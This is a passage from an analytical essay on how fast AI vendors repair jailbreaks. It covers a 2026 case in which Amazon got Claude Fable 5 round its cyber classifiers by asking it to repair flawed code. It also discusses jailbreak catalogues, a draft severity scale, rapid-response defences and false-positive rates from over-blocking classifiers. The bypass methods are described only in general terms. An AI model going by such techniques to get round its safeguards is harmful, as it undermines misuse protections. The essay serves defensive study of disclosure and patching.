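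| Lockdown Mode | Missing | Missing | Missing | 18 September 2026 | Fix confirmed, date missing |
| Encrypted reasoning | Missing | Missing | Acknowledged, date missing | Missing | Attacks no longer worked, date missing |

No row has exact dates for both the report and the fix, so an average repair time can't be calculated. Even with complete dates, six cases that somebody thought worth publicising would be a poor basis for an average.

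The resulting bias can be large. In an invented example, vendors receive 200 reports, fix 180 within a month and leave 20 open for a year. Journalists cover nine of the fixed cases (5%) and ten of the open ones (50%). More than half of the bypasses in the news are then ones that vendors left open for a year, although vendors fixed 90% of all the bypasses within a month.

The bias can also go in the opposite direction. Researchers who find a software flaw usually keep it private until the vendor has fixed it, as Check Point did, so public reports of these flaws tend to include a fix date. Jailbreaks more often make the news because they still work. The table would therefore tend to show software fixes working and language fixes failing even if both failed equally often. The technical reasons for trusting software fixes more are better evidence than these few cases.

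Bounty or disclosure records could correct for this if they covered every report a vendor received in a given period, with dates for the report, the fix and the repeat test. They would have to include reports that are still open. If a vendor fixed six of ten bypasses in 20 days each and never fixed the other four, the average time for completed fixes would be 20 days, which would hide the four failures. The records should also include reports the vendor rejected as out of scope, since there may be many of these for jailbreaks.

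0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme for AI, keeps a catalogue of many jailbreaks, which partly corrects for the focus on a few famous ones. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 on its successor, Opus 4.8. If 0DIN tested both models in the same way, at least 39 of the 130 (30%) no longer worked on Opus 4.8. The number could be higher, since some of the 91 may not have been among the 130.

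Only 11 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5, but 0DIN had to stop testing early when Anthropic suspended access to the model, and 0DIN expects that number to rise. The counts don't show how long fixes took, when Anthropic learned of each jailbreak, or whether it fixed any of them deliberately. They do suggest that Inception, which reportedly kept working on Claude, is not typical, although 91 jailbreaks still worked on Opus 4.8.

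## Claude Fable 5: a 19-day suspension and a new classifier

The dates of the suspension that cut short 0DIN's tests are better documented than those of any of the six vendor cases above. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations that use it to defend software against hackers. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with classifiers that send risky requests about hacking or biology to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Three days later, the US government restricted both models because of a reported bypass.

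| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Shortly after | An outsider claims a jailbreak, which Anthropic disputes |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic, and then US officials, about a different bypass |
| 12 June | The government imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
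| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns, with a new classifier |

The public claim came from Pliny the Liberator, a well-known jailbreaker. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny said a method using several AI agents had extracted useful information from Fable 5 on hacking, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that Pliny had bypassed the model's conversational refusals but not the separate classifiers, that the answers contained only general information, and that Fable 5 hadn't written some of them. Opus 4.8 may have written those, in which case anyone testing Fable 5 from outside needs to check which model replied before counting a success.

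Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found the bypass that led to the suspension. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

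Accounts differ on what the government asked for on 12 June. Herrera and Nolan report that it told Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models. An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. Nobody could have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes, so the option to fix the bypass may have made little practical difference.

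The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 p.m.

### How long the fix took

Fable 5 was offline for 19 days, but no public account gives how long Anthropic spent building the fix. If Amazon's report reached Anthropic between 9 and 11 June, as Herrera and Nolan's account implies, users got the fix 20 to 22 days later. That is an upper limit on the engineering time, because the new classifier existed before its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had tested the classifier by 30 June.

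Negotiation and approval took up part of the 19-day suspension. By 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the next day that some agencies had judged Fable 5 safe to return, but the Pentagon and the National Security Agency had yet to agree. Anthropic had probably finished most of the repair by then. In a post quoted by Paubox, Lutnick later described two weeks of joint work to "analyze and approve Fable 5", but that phrase covers both the repair and the approval process.

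The public could use the bypass for only a little over three days, from the launch until Anthropic switched the model off. Withdrawing a product ends the exposure at once, even before the flaw is fixed, but it also cuts off every legitimate user.

The 20 to 22 days is also not a good guide to how long ordinary repairs take, because few bypasses involve the Commerce Secretary. Anthropic considered this one minor and might otherwise have fixed it in a routine update or not at all. The approval process probably added time, but the pressure to restore the model probably made the engineering faster.

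### What the Amazon researchers found

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She says in an Atlantic article, quoted by Willison (2026), that Anthropic isn't paying her. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account. The researchers gave the models open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs.

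Moussouris argues that this is ordinary defensive work. Programmers need to ask for a fix, an explanation of why it matters, and a test showing that it works. She says removing the model's ability to provide these would make it worse at defence, and that export controls would do nothing to stop attackers, who can use other models.

Anthropic's own argument is that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The company found that several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. For one flaw, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit it. All eight models that Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. (Moussouris's repair tests and Anthropic's exploit demonstration may overlap, since a good test of a repair often has to attempt the attack that the repair should stop.)

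Anthropic said that the other models, which are publicly available, found the flaws without a bypass. The plain request, which serves as the control, already worked on them, so their success doesn't count as transfer in any useful sense.

The government has published much less. According to Anthropic, the order gave no specific details of the security concern. An official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because they did not reach the level Mythos had set. The worry makes sense, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. If only guardrails keep the public from using that ability, a way around them is alarming even when its first use is trivial.

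Officials had other grievances too. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of those approved to use Mythos. According to the same report, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the bypass or pause access.

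Anthropic's comparison shows that finding the flaws in Amazon's report did not require a model as strong as Fable 5. But known and planted flaws are a poor test of whether the same request could expose a serious, undiscovered flaw in important software. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the technique might have let a user draw on much more of Fable 5's ability. Neither Anthropic's account of the episode nor Moussouris's description of the report includes a test of this. The government's worry was therefore reasonable but unproven, at least on the public evidence. Cutting off every user was a drastic response to a demonstration that Haiku 4.5 could match.

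The finding still counts as a jailbreak in the plain sense, because Fable 5 did something Anthropic had set it to refuse. Anthropic calls it a borderline case. Its classifiers deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless to miss fewer harmful ones, and the company says the technique only bypassed blocks on requests within that safety margin.

### What "over 99%" measures

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. As with other blocked requests, the user gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8.

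Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could find the same flaws. When the new classifier blocks a request, the user may therefore get much the same answer from the older model. If the classifier improves safety, it does so in harder cases, where Fable 5 would find flaws that Opus 4.8 can't.

The 99% figure covers only the reported technique, not substantially reworded requests or other ways of reaching the same result. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts the figure is based on. To be 95% confident that a classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts, a tester would need about 300 attempts without a miss.

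It is also a rate per attempt. If 1% of attempts got through at random, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would be lower if the same few wordings accounted for all the misses.

Anthropic reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". Outside testing is better evidence than Anthropic's own assessment alone, although Anthropic is the one reporting the result. Because the praise covers both versions, it doesn't show how much the new classifier added.

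### The cost in false positives

Anthropic acknowledges that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it doesn't give a rate. Even a small increase can block many legitimate requests. In a hypothetical example, a service gets a million coding requests a day, and 100 of them use the bypass. A classifier that catches 99 of those and wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the rest would stop about 5,000 legitimate requests a day. Roughly 98% of the newly blocked requests would be legitimate.

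Moussouris had said that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, by which she meant that a fix would also hinder defenders. The classifier evidently did hinder them, so it doesn't exactly prove her wrong.

Users' impressions don't help much in estimating the size of the effect. A columnist at the law firm Steptoe found Fable 5 "even touchier" after its return, but gave only one example, patent questions about pharmaceutical products. Those would more likely have triggered the biology classifier, which Anthropic hadn't said it was changing.

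Anthropic loosened the safeguards over the following two months. In August it retrained the biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). On 1 September it released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. According to Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but still trigger more often than Claude Opus 5's.

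A vendor in a hurry can release a crude fix that blocks too much on the first day, then spend weeks narrowing it. The time to fix looks short because it leaves out those weeks, when some legitimate requests are still blocked.

A narrower classifier could also make the old bypass work again. No one appears to have published a repeat of Amazon's test on Fable 5.1. Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for that model, but nobody outside the government seems to have thought Amazon's finding was critical.

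### A draft scale for severity

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how bad the bypass was. In early July, the company published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each step is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

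An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores:

| Axis | Scores low when | Scores high when |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can do as much | It gives expert-level help with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skill and many tries | It works on the first or second try |
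| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

The total gives a minimum level. Assessors can assign a higher one, for example when a jailbreak exposes a serious unknown flaw in widely used software or when no fix is likely soon. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or well known it is.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero for capability gain today because every scanner now detects the flaw.

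By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass would also be rated CJS-0, because weaker models could do the same work. That is the lowest rating on the scale, which Anthropic drafted after the bypass had led to Fable 5's suspension for all users. An assessor who thought the technique could uncover harder flaws would give it some capability gain, and its discoverability would then count heavily because the request is so ordinary. The scale wouldn't have settled the dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether the technique can uncover harder flaws, which a few days of testing could answer.

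Because this scale measures gain against other tools, if one company releases a strong model with weak guardrails, jailbreaks of other companies' models become less severe on the scale and less urgent to fix. That is logical for a single jailbreak, but it means few jailbreaks would rate as severe if guardrails were poor across the industry.

Most wins in password games would not count in Anthropic's scoring, because it excludes tricks that make Claude reveal its system prompt, which is close to what players do in Gandalf. A published game technique would count only if someone adapted it to get dangerous hacking help, and its score would then be higher because the technique was public. Its breadth would depend largely on how well it transferred between tasks.

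The draft still gives little guidance on repair priorities. Anthropic promises to begin deploying preliminary measures immediately for the most severe class and says it is creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock, but it sets no deadlines for the other levels. As a hypothetical example, a vendor could promise repairs within a day for CJS-4, within a week for CJS-3 and by the next scheduled retraining for CJS-2, with no promise for lower levels. Deadlines like these would let outsiders check what share of repairs arrived on time.

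They would also address a complaint from people who report jailbreaks. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave says that AI companies dispute severity, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee to act on a finding. A shared scale helps with disputes over severity, but it doesn't help with the other two problems unless each level comes with a deadline.

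### Patching every 24 hours

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) assumes a fixed repair time. It presents a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each step, in which an imaginary developer argues that its guardrails keep the risk of large-scale harm below a chosen threshold. The developer collects jailbreaks from its classifiers, the internet and a bounty programme, adds them to the training data, and updates both the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours.

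Such speed matters because the guardrails work by wasting an attacker's time. The paper considers a novice with less than $30,000 who needs at least two weeks, and many answers, to have any chance of causing large-scale harm. In its model, getting past the guardrails adds to the time the project would take anyway, and most novices give up if the total is long enough.

Suppose a project needs 60 answers and the novice can make use of three a day, so it takes 20 days without guardrails. Suppose also that finding a working bypass takes two days. If the developer closes each bypass after a day of use, the novice needs 20 of them, and the project takes 60 days. If each bypass lasts 19 days, two are enough, and the project takes 24. (These numbers are invented, apart from the three answers a day, which is the paper's own assumption.)

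A hired tester who finds a universal jailbreak could get every answer on the list in one afternoon, before the daily patch arrives, but a real novice couldn't use the answers that fast. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer patch during the test every 24 hours or after three successful queries, whichever comes first. The three-query limit is only as reliable as the experts' judgement of how many answers a novice can use in a day.

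The paper also gives the developer a month to respond if the overall risk estimate is heading for the threshold. In that month, the developer can strengthen the guardrails or, if that fails, restrict access. In the paper's example simulation, the risk crossed the threshold three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a response within a month would have been soon enough. The researchers call the one-month period arbitrary.

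This reasoning applies much better to slow projects than to hacking. A competent attacker might need only one answer containing a working exploit, and a patch the next morning would be too late. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast harms as an open problem.

The 24-hour figure is also a design assumption, and there is no record of any company achieving it. Anthropic said it aimed to strengthen its earlier classifiers in "days to weeks". A daily schedule would leave little time to measure false positives, which increased with the Fable 5 fix even though Anthropic had up to three weeks to work on it.

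### Learning a defence from one example

The *Rapid Response* experiments of 2024 are the best evidence that very fast patching is technically possible. Peng and colleagues retrained a classifier on up to 1,000 imitations of a single example of each attack technique. Across three target models, this cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6% and of altered versions by 93.6%.

When the researchers trained the classifier on the original examples alone, 12% of attacks across both kinds still succeeded. Training with the full set of imitations reduced this to about 1.3%. Writing more imitations helped more than using a stronger model to write them.

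"Rapid" refers to how few examples the defence needs. The experiments don't measure how long a company would take to notice a jailbreak, retrain the defence, test it and release it. They also assume that the company can recognise harmful answers after sending them, which is difficult when an answer looks like a routine bug fix.

Variants of the Amazon technique would probably get past Fable 5's new classifier more often than the original. In the laboratory, the success rate of familiar attacks fell by 99.6% and that of altered attacks by 93.6%, so altered attacks kept 16 times as much of their original success rate (6.4% against 0.4%). Anthropic's figure of over 99% is for the familiar kind. It isn't directly comparable with the laboratory figures, because it is the share of attempts blocked and they are reductions from an earlier success rate.

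The laboratory classifier barely increased refusals of harmless requests, whereas Anthropic's new one increased them more. The attacks may explain the difference. Peng and colleagues used ciphers, elaborate fictional scenarios and long lists of fake answers, which seldom occur in honest conversations, but the Amazon technique was a request that programmers routinely make. More imitations of an attack won't help a classifier distinguish it from ordinary requests that look the same.

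Peng and colleagues add that fast patching is a poor main defence when one harmful answer can do great damage. It works better when an attacker needs sustained access, or when people tend to try a jailbreak on minor requests first, which gives the company a chance to notice it.

### What a faster fix is worth

A simple formula shows how repair time affects exposure. Suppose that bypasses appear at random at an average rate of *r* per day, and that each stays open for *d* days. At any moment, the open ones are those that appeared in the last *d* days. Their average number is *rd*, and the chance that there are none is e^(−*rd*), so:

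chance that at least one is open = 1 − e^(−*rd*)

If a new bypass appeared every 30 days on average and each took 19 days to repair, the product would have at least one known, unrepaired bypass about 47% of the time (1 − e^(−19/30)), or about 171 days a year. If each repair took one day, this would fall to about 3% of the time, or about 12 days a year.

| Each bypass stays open for | One new bypass a month | One new bypass a week |
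|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 13% |
| 7 days | 21% | 63% |
| 19 days | 47% | 93% |

The 19 days are a hypothetical repair time for a product that stays online, chosen to match the length of Fable 5's suspension. Nobody could attack Fable 5 itself during that time because it was switched off.

The formula assumes that bypasses arrive independently and at a steady rate. They probably cluster after a launch, when many people are looking for them, and one discovery often leads to several variants. The formula also counts all bypasses equally, but a vendor could count only those at CJS-3 or above, which would make *r* much smaller and the answer more useful.

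*d* is counted from when an attacker can first use the bypass, which may be long before the vendor learns of it. If attackers kept each bypass secret for 60 days and the vendor then fixed it in one day, *d* would be 61 and the chance about 87%. That vendor would gain more from better monitoring or a larger bounty than from faster retraining.

The formula's most important assumption is that fixes hold. If one fix in ten failed and left the bypass open permanently, the chance that at least one bypass was open after a year of monthly bypasses would be about 83% with 19-day repairs and 71% with one-day repairs. If every fix held, the chance would be 47% even with 19-day repairs.
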